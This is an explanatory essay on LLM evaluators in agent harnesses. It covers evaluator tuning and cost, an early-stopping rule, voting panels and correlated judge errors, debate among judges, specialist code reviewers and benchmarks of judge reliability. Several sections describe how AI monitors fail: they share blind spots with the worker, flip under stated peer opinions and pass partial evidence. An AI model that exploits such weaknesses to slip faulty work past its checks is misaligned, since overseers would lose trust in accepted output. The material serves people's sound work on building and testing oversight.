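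The evaluator needed several rounds of tuning to become this useful. In early runs it found real faults, dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Such false acceptances lower the quality of accepted work more than any other error. It also tested superficially and missed bugs in less obvious situations. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts a person would have disagreed with, changed its instructions to address them, and ran it again. After tuning, it still missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features.

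Tuning of this kind doesn't always work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes six rounds of adjustments to a judge of code quality, tested on 54 repositories that experts had labelled. Four of the rounds refined the rubric, for example by tightening the score definitions and capping scores for known defects, but didn't improve the judge. The only gain came from requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score. Rajasekaran had no comparable set of labels, so the evidence that that tuning worked is one person's reading of the logs.

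When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran tried to simplify the harness. An earlier drastic cut had made the results worse without showing which parts mattered, so this time Rajasekaran removed one part at a time. Removing the sprints first moved the evaluator's checks to the end of the build.

With this harness, turning a one-line request into a music production program took about four hours and cost $124. The worker stayed on task for more than two hours of building, and the evaluator then found that important features were missing, including control panels for the instruments. In a further round, it reported that the record button captured no sound. The finished program could arrange and mix a short song but was far from professional quality. Claude can't hear, which limited the evaluator's feedback on the music itself.

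### When an evaluator is worth its cost

Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth the expense when a task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone. The applications were close to that limit for Opus 4.5, and the evaluator found significant problems throughout. Opus 4.6 could handle more of the work unaided, so the evaluator became unnecessary on easier tasks, though it still helped with the hardest parts of a build. Rajasekaran based these conclusions on reading the runs and did not publish a comparison with runs that had no evaluator.

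The formula for accepted work supports the same conclusion. The table below assumes 100 equally hard tasks, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3. It also assumes that the system retries each task until the evaluator accepts an attempt, and that an evaluation costs as much as an attempt.

| Worker's success rate | Wrong results, no evaluator | Wrong results, with evaluator | Extra cost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
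| 30% | 70 | 44 | 12 attempts |
| 70% | 30 | 12.5 | 10 attempts |
| 95% | 5 | 1.7 | 40 attempts |

Avoiding an error costs about four times as much when the worker is right 95 percent of the time as when it is right 70 percent of the time. That may still be worth it for a program that handles payments, but not for one that drafts internal emails.

A stronger worker can also make the evaluator less accurate. Iyengar compared 17 models on short programming problems, using a basic set of tests as the evaluator and a more thorough set as the answer key. GPT-4o made fewer mistakes than Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but the basic tests accepted 31 percent of GPT-4o's wrong programs and only 1.5 percent of Vicuna-7B's. A developer who upgrades the worker therefore has to measure f again before deciding whether to keep the evaluator.

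Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checking those of models from a different family. Graders that use the same model as the worker, as in the charging run, may therefore be less effective. But the finding may not apply to the charging run, because its grader could open the cited pages, while the models in the study checked answers by reasoning alone.

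More agents also mean more coordination. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes teams that built separate agents for planning, execution, review and iteration. The teams found that the agents lost context at every handoff and spent more tokens coordinating than doing the work. Anthropic advises starting with a single agent.

### Stopping a run before it finishes

Stopping attempts early when they are likely to fail can reduce the computation spent on evaluation. An evaluator can score the worker's progress after each step, but the harness needs a rule for how low a score must be to end the run.

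A low cut-off can stop many runs that would have succeeded, even when the scores are accurate probabilities of success. Suppose 99 percent of runs have a 0.5 percent chance of succeeding and the other 1 percent have a 50 percent chance. Stopping every run with less than a 1 percent chance would end about half of the runs that were going to succeed, because so many runs are in the low-scoring group.

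Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, give this example and propose a rule that limits how many successful runs the harness stops. If S₁, …, Sₜ are the scores up to step t, the rule uses the ratio

Mₜ = p₀(S₁, …, Sₜ) / p₁(S₁, …, Sₜ),

where p₀ is the probability density of those scores among runs that end in a wrong answer, and p₁ is their density among runs that end in a correct one. An M of 4 means that the scores are four times as typical of a failure as of a success.

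Nobody knows the two densities exactly, so the method estimates the ratio from past runs whose outcomes are known. It trains a simple classifier to predict success from the scores so far. If the classifier gives a probability g, and a share π of past runs succeeded, then

Mₜ ≈ ((1 − g)/g) × (π/(1 − π)).

Suppose 70 percent of past runs succeeded, but after three steps the classifier gives the current run a 40 percent chance of success. Then M is (0.6/0.4) × (0.7/0.3) = 3.5.

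The harness stops the run if M rises above a threshold c. To choose c, the method records the highest M reached in each of a separate set of successful past runs. It uses the highest value because the harness checks M after every step, and a single value above c ends the run. It then sets c high enough that few successful runs should cross it, with a margin for the limited number of examples.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of past runs, the rule is guaranteed to stop no more than a share α of successful runs. Setting the threshold c requires at least log δ / log(1 − α) successful runs, or 49 for α = 0.09 and δ = 0.01. Training the classifier requires other runs. If there are too few successful runs to set the threshold, the method sets c to infinity and never stops a run.

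The guarantee keeps the true acceptance rate at or above 1 − α but does not limit the false acceptance rate. This suits a developer who wants to save computation without losing much good work. A developer who cares more about the quality of accepted work could swap the roles of success and failure. Sadhuka and colleagues note that this would limit the share of failing runs that the rule misses.

The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the past ones. A new worker, a new evaluator or a harder mix of tasks can violate that assumption, and the developer then has to collect new examples. Because α is an average over all successful runs, the rule could stop a far larger share of successful runs on one kind of task than on another.

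Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics and general questions, using three agents. On all six, the share of successful runs that the method stopped was below the chosen limit. The table shows the results at a limit of 40 percent for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches.

| Rule | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on the raw score | 84% | 60% |
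| Same threshold method, raw score instead of M | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

The savings were smaller than they might appear from these figures. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the agent kept 86 percent of its original accuracy while using 84 percent of the tokens. Skipping 16 percent of the problems at random would have done almost as well. The best result, on one dataset, was 90 percent of the accuracy with 80 percent of the tokens. The scores limited how well the stopping rule could work, because they ranked a successful run above a failing one only 59 to 70 percent of the time.

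## Using several evaluators together

A harness can use several evaluators, usually in one of three designs. In a panel, several judges answer the same question about the same work, and a rule such as a majority vote combines their verdicts to cancel out individual mistakes. Specialist evaluators each look for one kind of fault, so that together they find more kinds. In a two-stage design, a later evaluator checks what an earlier one reported, mostly to remove false alarms.

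### Majority and unanimous votes

Suppose three judges each have the rates used earlier, a true acceptance rate of 0.9 and a false acceptance rate of 0.3, and their errors are independent. All three accept wrong work with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, and exactly two accept it with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189. A majority therefore accepts 21.6 percent of wrong work. The last two columns of the table assume that 70 percent of the worker's attempts are correct.

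| Rule | Correct work accepted | Wrong work accepted | Correct share of accepted work | Attempts per acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 30% | 87.5% | 1.4 |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 21.6% | 91.3% | 1.3 |
| All three must accept | 72.9% | 2.7% | 98.4% | 1.9 |

The majority rule lowers both error rates slightly. Unanimity removes nine-tenths of the wrong acceptances but also rejects more than a quarter of the correct work, so it suits tasks where the worker can easily try again. Even if the harness stops at the first rejection, unanimity needs about 4.5 evaluations per accepted piece, compared with 1.4 for a single judge.

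If the three judges always make the same mistakes, unanimity and majority voting both accept 90 percent of correct work and 30 percent of wrong work, the same as a single judge. Partly shared errors can remove most of the gain. Suppose all three judges accept the same 20 percent of wrong work, and each independently accepts 12.5 percent of the rest. Each judge still accepts 30 percent of wrong work (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), but a unanimous panel accepts 20.2 percent, instead of 2.7 percent with independent errors, and a majority accepts 23.4 percent.

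Adding more judges can't bring either figure below 20 percent. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses this limit, which it calls a blind-spot ceiling. The same mathematics applies to both a panel of related models and one model asked several times.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had more options, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from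 different companies and had different architectures.

These figures describe models' answers rather than judges' verdicts, but they matter for a judge that has no reference answer and must work out its own. Such a judge will accept a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake as the worker. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

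Kohli measured the problem in a panel. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven companies decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

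where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the judges always err together. The measured φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 67.5 percent for its average member and 71.8 percent for its best. Kohli estimates that a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 percent of the time. On three other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. A panel may still help a developer who doesn't know which judge is best, but a developer with enough labelled examples to find out can often use that judge alone.

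Unanimous verdicts from the nine judges were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if the judges had been independent. A harness that treats unanimity as near certainty would therefore accept many wrong verdicts.

Some of this overlap could come from ambiguous sentences, where the judges agreed on a reasonable reading that most people did not choose. But on the pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Using models from different companies helped little, and the two judges with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation. Excluding one unstable method, more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the lost accuracy. The models are from 2025 or earlier and the tasks had short, fixed answers, so the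 correlation may differ for current judges of code or reports.

Voting helped more in a panel of six small models that screened text for harmful content. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026), the models flagged an average of 36.4 percent of harmless items, and a majority vote reduced this to 21.6 percent. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have reduced it to 8.6 percent, so the actual improvement was about half as large as expected.

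Judges may also share errors because they share a rubric. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language model judges the cases and criteria behind 84 confident errors by another kind of evaluator. The judges repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected by chance. Confident errors are probably easier to repeat than ordinary ones. One explanation in the paper is that the criterion's wording clearly pointed to one answer while the human label gave another. If so, rewriting the criterion or checking the label would help more than adding a fourth judge, which would read the same wording.

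### Measuring the overlap between worker and evaluator

The overlap that matters most in a revision loop is between the worker's mistakes and the evaluator's blind spots. A high false acceptance rate doesn't prove that they overlap, because the evaluator may be lenient with everyone, or the worker's mistakes may be hard for any evaluator to see. A developer can separate these explanations in four steps:

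1. Collect wrong outputs from the worker and from several other models on the same tasks, with people or reliable tests confirming that they are wrong.
2. Remove anything that identifies which model wrote each output.
3. Have at least two evaluators judge all of them. Every acceptance is then a false acceptance.
4. Compare how often each evaluator accepts the worker's errors and the other models' errors.

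Suppose the results look like this:

| Evaluator | Accepts the worker's errors | Accepts other models' errors |
|---|---|---|
| A, the same model as the worker | 40% | 25% |
| B, a different model | 20% | 20% |

Evaluator A misses 25 percent of other agents' errors and 40 percent of the worker's, while evaluator B misses 20 percent of both. A is more lenient in general, which explains the difference between 25 and 20 percent. But A's higher miss rate on the worker's errors suggests that it shares blind spots with the worker.

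*Verification Mirage* (2026) applied a larger version of this design to questions about medical images. After adjusting for each evaluator's leniency and for how easily each worker's errors passed, it found that all six evaluators were more likely to accept their own errors. Lu and colleagues used a rougher estimate that needs fewer labels. They measured how similar two models' solutions were and found that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from workers whose solutions resembled their own.

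The wrong outputs should come from the current worker, because evaluators may easily catch planted faults and still miss the ones the worker actually makes. *Variation in Verification* (2025) suggests why stronger workers' errors are harder to detect: an early mistake carries through the rest of the solution, so the steps are consistent with each other and the result looks sound.

When a panel chooses between two workers' outputs, a shared blind spot can also favour one of them. In 18.5 percent of comparisons in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), panels with one judge from the same model family as a candidate reached a different result from a balanced panel of four. Removing one family from a balanced panel changed 2.2 to 13.4 percent of results, so part of the difference may come from changing the panel in any way. A developer can check how much a result depends on any one judge by recounting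 the votes with each judge left out in turn.

### Debate among judges

When three judges vote, two who missed a false citation overrule the one who noticed it. If they debate first, the one who noticed can point it out to the others. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which a judge gives a verdict and a critic, encouraged by its instructions to disagree, replies. This continues for several turns, and the judge's last verdict counts.

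In ChatEval, a 2024 system, judges with different roles discussed an answer. According to the survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), the system improved the correlation with human ratings by roughly 10 to 16 percent over a single judge. But a group of judges also produces more verdicts than a single judge, so this comparison cannot show how much the discussion itself contributed.

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested debate among judges that decided whether answers were correct. Three small models gave verdicts, then criticised and revised them for up to five rounds. No debate beat its strongest member working alone. The most accurate debate, among copies of a single model, scored 0.77 percentage points below that model alone, and the best debate among different models scored 3.29 points below its strongest member. The best three-judge vote without debate beat the best single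 judge by only 0.06 points. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives judges little to discuss, so a confident wrong verdict can spread to a judge that was right. Their judges also had the reference answer, so discussion had less to uncover than it might in a review of a long report.

#### Why discussion may not beat a vote

Most other evidence comes from agents that answer questions rather than judge work. In *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), a single copy of the small model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1 percent across seven tasks. Five copies averaged 76.9 percent with a simple vote and 73.8 percent with the best form of debate. On the task closest to judging, predicting which of two replies people preferred, some forms of debate beat the vote by a few points, but accuracy stayed close to 50 percent.

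Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why debate may add nothing on average. They represent an agent's belief as a weight for each possible answer, and each round adds one to an answer's weight for every peer that chose it. If α₁ is the weight on the correct answer, A is the total weight, and c of n peers give the correct answer, the agent's new belief in the correct answer is

(α₁ + c) / (A + n).

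Suppose an agent has a weight of 6 on the correct answer and 4 on wrong ones, so its belief in the correct answer is 60 percent. If its five peers are also right 60 percent of the time, it will see three correct answers on average, and its new belief will be (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), which is still 60 percent. An individual agent's belief may rise or fall, but the expected belief stays the same. In this model, agents only count their peers' answers. An argument that exposes a false citation would be more persuasive than one that defends it, and debate can help only if agents respond to that difference.

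#### When debate moves judges towards a wrong answer

Debate is most likely to do harm when most of the judges are wrong. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, showed GPT-4o four peers' answers and controlled how many were correct. Its accuracy was 14 percent with one correct peer, 61 percent with two and 89 percent with three. A lone judge that has found a real fault may therefore fail to convince the others.

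Judges can also follow a stated opinion that comes with no argument. In another part of their experiment, Hu and Qu told all six reviewers that six invented peers had chosen the wrong label. On harmless items, this raised the average reviewer's false-alarm rate to 87.5 percent and the majority's to 100 percent, compared with 56.5 and 43.0 percent when the peers abstained. The reviewers followed a push towards "unsafe" about 75 percent of the time but a push towards "safe" only 17 percent of the time, so the panel missed only slightly more harmful items. Larger commercial models' responses varied widely. Giving every judge a summary that says "the earlier reviewer found serious problems" could have a similar effect, so it is safer to collect the judges' verdicts before showing them anyone else's.

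*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) examined when agents change their minds. In debate, 65 percent of one small model's answer changes were already settled once it had read a peer's message, before it wrote any reasoning, compared with 22 percent when it reconsidered without peers. The explanation an agent writes after changing its answer may therefore reveal little about what persuaded it.

#### Separating debate from extra samples

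To measure what debate adds, a developer has to compare it with a vote that uses a similar amount of computation, and with judges that reconsider their verdicts without seeing one another's. Hao and colleagues made these comparisons with five GPT-4o agents on 4,900 multiple-choice questions. The agents took a second turn only when they had disagreed on a question.

| Condition | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
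|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote of five | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Vote after each reconsiders alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after seeing peers' answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Vote after seeing peers' answers and reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Full debate scores 2.2 points higher than one agent but no higher than agents that reconsider alone, and it uses 57 percent more tokens than they do. It corrected 107 majority answers that were wrong after agents reconsidered alone, but made another 107 that were right wrong. On the questions where the agents disagreed, 37 percent of individual answers changed even without peers, so counting how often agents change their answers greatly overstates the influence of debate.

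Other comparisons with equal computation give similar results. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), voting matched or beat debate at 93 percent of 980 token budgets, and debate was significantly better at 0.5 percent. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found that debate among small models repairs errors. Teams of different models overturned 64 percent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43 percent for teams of identical models. But a majority vote over nine independent samples did at least as well as debate overall.

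Debate may be more useful when the judges have different evidence. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, found that agents discussing opinion questions switched answers in only about 5 percent of turns, and that telling one agent to disagree barely raised that rate. Qian suggests giving agents different information or tools, though the experiment did not test this. A 2024 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, which Qian cites, is consistent with the suggestion. In that experiment, debate helped a judge answer questions about an article that only the debaters could read.

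### Specialists and a second check

Specialists avoid some of the problems of a panel because they look for different things. In Anthropic's Claude Code Review, several agents examine a code change at the same time, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks each suspected problem against what the code does. The service removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments.

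The second stage is useful because false alarms add up when any specialist can raise one. Suppose four specialists each report a false problem in 10 percent of sound changes, independently of each other. At least one false report appears in 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34 percent of sound changes. If a second stage dismisses 80 percent of false reports, this falls to 1 − 0.98⁴ = 8 percent. If the second stage also keeps 95 percent of real findings, the share of bugs reported in a specialist's area falls from, say, 80 percent to 76 percent.

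A second stage that checks only the problems specialists report cannot catch a bug they all missed. To reduce false acceptances, it would have to re-examine the work that passed. This amounts to requiring two evaluators to agree, and is equally vulnerable to blind spots they share. In Code Review, every agent also receives the same `REVIEW.md`, so a mistaken rule in that file can mislead both the specialists and the agents that check their findings.

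*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect. This probably understates the error rate, because an engineer may ignore a bad comment without marking it, and Anthropic doesn't report how many findings the engineers rated. Anthropic also gives no figure for missed bugs, and a reviewer that reported only obvious faults could do just as well on this measure.

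After Anthropic adopted Code Review, the share of its changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 percent. The service found problems in 84 percent of changes longer than 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 findings, and in 31 percent of those under 50 lines. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. These figures show that the service produces many comments that Anthropic's engineers rarely dispute, but not how much the specialists and the second stage each contribute.

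The error rate may also differ on other companies' code. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) reports a pilot with 100 programming problems in which the same group of reviewer models had false-alarm rates about 40 percentage points apart on two collections of problems. Part of the gap may come from flaws in the reference solutions, in which case some of the apparent false alarms were real errors that the reviewers had found.

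## Testing whether an evaluator is reliable

The calculations so far have taken an evaluator's true acceptance rate t and false acceptance rate f as given. To measure them, a developer needs outputs whose correct verdicts are already known. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect outputs that workers produced on real tasks, including plenty of wrong ones.
2. Have at least two trained people label every output independently, without seeing the evaluator's verdicts.
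3. Settle their disagreements by going back to the evidence. The results are the *human reference labels*, the answer key for the test.
4. Run the evaluator on the same outputs, with the prompt, tools and settings it will have in use.
5. Report t and f separately for each category of criterion, along with the number of abstentions.

The categories matter because an average can hide a weakness. An evaluator that checks formatting almost perfectly but factual claims poorly may have a respectable overall score and still approve false reports.

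### Making the answer key

Peng and colleagues followed this procedure for RuVerBench. Each of its 2,458 items contains an agent's output, one criterion, and a label that states whether the output meets it. The output is a research report in 1,615 items and a record of a coding agent's work in the other 843. The researchers tested several professional annotation teams on a pilot set, chose the most accurate team for each domain, and reviewed its mistakes with the annotators. The chosen teams and an internal group then labelled the items separately. They agreed on 90.4 percent of them, and the researchers rechecked the remaining 235 or so. The labelling took about 500 hours of skilled work, or about 12 minutes per item.

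The annotators followed written rules for borderline cases. They accepted paraphrases but were strict about exact numbers and formats. An output passed only if it contained positive evidence, so an agent's plan to run a test did not count as running it. Without such rules, two careful people can read the same record correctly and still give different labels.

Rechecking only the disagreements saves a lot of time, but it misses any mistake that both groups made. If 5 percent of the labels in an answer key are wrong, a perfect evaluator would appear to be right only 95 percent of the time.

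The way a developer collects the outputs can also spoil the test. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) warns about labels based on how an item was made instead of on someone reading it. Suppose a developer labels everything from a strong model as correct and everything from an older one as wrong. Even if every label happens to be right, a judge could get a perfect score by recognising the older model's plainer formatting. To prevent this, the developer should include both correct and wrong outputs from each worker.

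Some criteria have no single correct label. Two sensible readers may disagree about whether a reply is rude, and a majority vote hides that both answers are defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues found in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) that the standard method of reducing several ratings to one label can select a judge that performs up to 34 percent worse than one selected by an alternative method. For such criteria, it is better to keep all the ratings and check whether a reasonable share of people gave the same verdict as the judge.

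### Balanced accuracy and Cohen's kappa

The simplest way to score an evaluator is to count how often it agrees with the reference labels. As the earlier example of feedback on students' programs showed, this can make a useless evaluator look good when most of the work is correct. Two other measures make the problem visible. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the evaluator's accuracy on correct work and its accuracy on wrong work:

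balanced accuracy = (t + (1 − f)) / 2.

*Cohen's kappa* compares the observed agreement with the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the evaluator's verdict matches the label. If a share c of the items are labeled as passing and the evaluator passes a share a, chance agreement is pₑ = ca + (1 − c)(1 − a). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

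If 90 of 100 outputs are correct and a judge passes all 100, it agrees with the labels 90 percent of the time. But t and f are both 1, so its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0)/2 = 50 percent, the same as a coin toss. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 0. The table compares this judge with the evaluator from the earlier examples.

| Evaluator | Share of work that is correct | Agreement | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
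|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0 |
| t = 0.9, f = 0.3 | 90% | 88% | 80% | 0.47 |
| t = 0.9, f = 0.3 | 70% | 84% | 80% | 0.61 |

Raw agreement favours a judge that passes everything. Kappa avoids this problem, but it depends on the mix of work being judged, and can rise from 0.47 to 0.61 when that mix changes even if the evaluator's error rates stay the same. For this reason, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue against using kappa when the true labels are known. Kappa is suited to comparing two annotators when neither one's labels are assumed to be correct, as with the two groups that labelled RuVerBench, whose kappa was 0.808.

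Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing a judge that will compare models. If a judge has a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f, the difference it measures between two models is the real difference multiplied by t − f, or *Youden's J*. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, a real gap of 10 points appears as 6. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so the judge with the highest balanced accuracy preserves the most of the real difference. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, selecting by balanced accuracy identified the judge that ranked models best in 75.2 percent of cases, compared with 67.5 percent for plain accuracy.

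The paper's case for balanced accuracy is weaker when an evaluator decides what to accept. In one of its examples, two judges look for 83 safety violations in 1,000 responses. Judge A misses 20 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while judge B misses 36 and raises 69. Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy, but a team that has to investigate every alarm might prefer B. The same problem arises in a revision loop. An evaluator with t = 0.6 and f = 0.1 has a balanced accuracy of 75 percent, compared with 80 percent for the one in the table, yet it produced a better selection of accepted work in the earlier calculation. A developer therefore needs to see t and f as well as any single score.

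### How well models apply a rubric

Peng and colleagues tested 18 models on RuVerBench in spring 2026. They computed balanced accuracy for each category of criterion and averaged the results. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
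| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human reference score | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The other models were GLM-5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash, Seed 2.0 Pro, Qwen3.6 Max Preview, three more versions of Qwen3.5, MiMo v2.5 Pro, and two sizes of GPT-OSS. Several of these developers have since released newer models, so the scores probably understate what the best current judges can do.

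The best judges were about as accurate as people. On coding, GPT-5.4 scored between the two trained human groups, a hired team at 94.8 and an internal group at 86.2, whose average is the human score. The comparison slightly favours the people, because wherever the two groups agreed, their label became the answer key.

Raw agreement would have been misleading here, because people marked 83 percent of the coding criteria as met.

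On research reports, judges did better on formatting than on reasoning and facts. GPT-5.4, for instance, scored 95.1 on format and 86.4 on logic. On coding records, judges were generally weakest on tool use and compliance with project rules, which require following an agent's actions through a long record. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.0 on judging whether the agent did the requested task, but 72.1 on judging whether it used its tools properly.

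The judges mostly erred by accepting partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion or by adding requirements that the criterion did not contain. In one example, the criterion was that a coding assistant must not reveal its hidden instructions. A user asked the assistant to paste a secret key, and it refused but quoted the instruction that forbade it. The judge passed the reply because the assistant had kept the key secret.

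GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 often failed on different items. The errors of any two overlapped by an average of 16.1 percent for research reports and 20.6 percent for coding records. Peng and colleagues conclude that the errors depend more on the model than on the difficulty of the criterion. But if overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent judges with these accuracies would overlap by only about 4 and 7 percent. The errors would then still be correlated, as they were in the panels described earlier.

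#### Prompt wording, batching and voting

Tests of how to run a judge also used six of the models, on a fifth of the benchmark. A strict prompt required an output to meet the criterion explicitly and completely to pass, while a flexible one allowed equivalent wording. On coding records, the strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. On research reports, no score changed by more than 4 points.

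Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording, but Kimi, the strongest of the six on coding, is an exception. The subset was also small. If it had the same mix as the full benchmark, it contained only about 29 coding criteria that the agent had failed, so one changed verdict could move a model's overall score by almost two points. It is safer to conclude that a prompt that helps one judge may harm another, so developers should test each combination of prompt and judge.

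Asking a judge to check several criteria in one call lowered accuracy mainly on coding records. Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helped more on coding records than on research reports, and most of the gain came from the first three to five votes.

### Why one benchmark is not enough

A judge that does well on one test may do badly on another. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, using about 541,000 judgments. In all three, the judge chooses the better of two answers. The labels in MT-Bench are human preferences, those in JudgeBench mark the objectively correct answer, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one.

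Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three benchmarks. Some of these shifts mean little, because kappa on MT-Bench ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51 and tiny differences decided the ranking. JudgeBench separated the judges much more clearly, with kappas from 0.27 to 0.88. The benchmarks also test different abilities, such as predicting which answer people like or finding the correct one. A test with objective answers therefore deserves more weight when an evaluator will check code or calculations.

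On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than its raw agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, agreed with people 84.9 percent of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but their estimate of about one-third accounts for only part of it. With that estimate, 84.9 percent agreement would give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333)/0.667 = 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. Raw agreement leaves out pairs that people rated as ties, whereas kappa seems to include them, so a judge that rarely declares a tie would have a much lower kappa but the same raw agreement. The gap is still a reason to report both numbers and state which items each one covers.

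Norman and colleagues also asked 17 of the judges the same questions several times and swapped the order of the two answers. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent on MT-Bench, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But it strongly favoured one position, choosing the answer there about 69 percent of the time instead of 50. On JudgeBench, swapping the answers changed its verdict in 37 percent of pairs, compared with about 2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also highly consistent but strongly favoured one position.

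None of the 21 judges showed more than a very small preference for longer answers, a bias that had worried earlier researchers. This result comes from one prompt and one benchmark, with reasoning switched off or limited in the models that normally reason before answering.

### Tests that need no human labels

Swapping two answers is a test of stability. It needs no human labels because the developer knows how the verdict should respond to the change, whether or not the original verdict was right. Similar tests work for other changes:

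| Change | What the verdict should do |
|---|---|
| Swap the order of two answers | Favour the same answer |
| Reword the output but keep its meaning | Stay the same |
| Make it longer or shorter but keep the same facts | Stay the same |
| Change blank lines, spacing or indentation | Stay the same |
| Repeat the request exactly | Stay the same |
| Edit the output so that it breaks the criterion | Become a fail |

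The test in the last row goes beyond stability and checks whether the judge notices a real fault. The developer knows the right verdict because they put the fault there.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source program from RAND, a US research institute, that automates these tests. One model rewrites each output, another checks that the rewrite had the intended effect, and a person can then accept, edit or reject it. The program runs the judge on the results and reports how often the judge gave the expected verdict.

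For agents, the program edits the record of what an agent did. Dev and colleagues used it to edit 16 records so that they broke a criterion. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each detected the violation in 14 records, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 11. When the edits made records meet the criterion, Opus accepted 15 of 16 and Gemini only 12. With so few cases, these differences could easily be chance. People also had to correct 14 of the 16 records edited to break a criterion, partly because the model that wrote the edits had safety restrictions.

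Results from stability tests should be compared with how the judges score unchanged items. On a set of student essays graded from 1 to 6, the four judges gave the expected score 37.5 percent of the time when the essays were unchanged, 35 percent after a change in the blank lines between paragraphs, and 60 percent after rewording. Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting disturbs judges more than wording does, but the blank lines may have made almost no difference. On another benchmark, the judges did better after formatting changes than after rewording. Each of these tests used only ten items.

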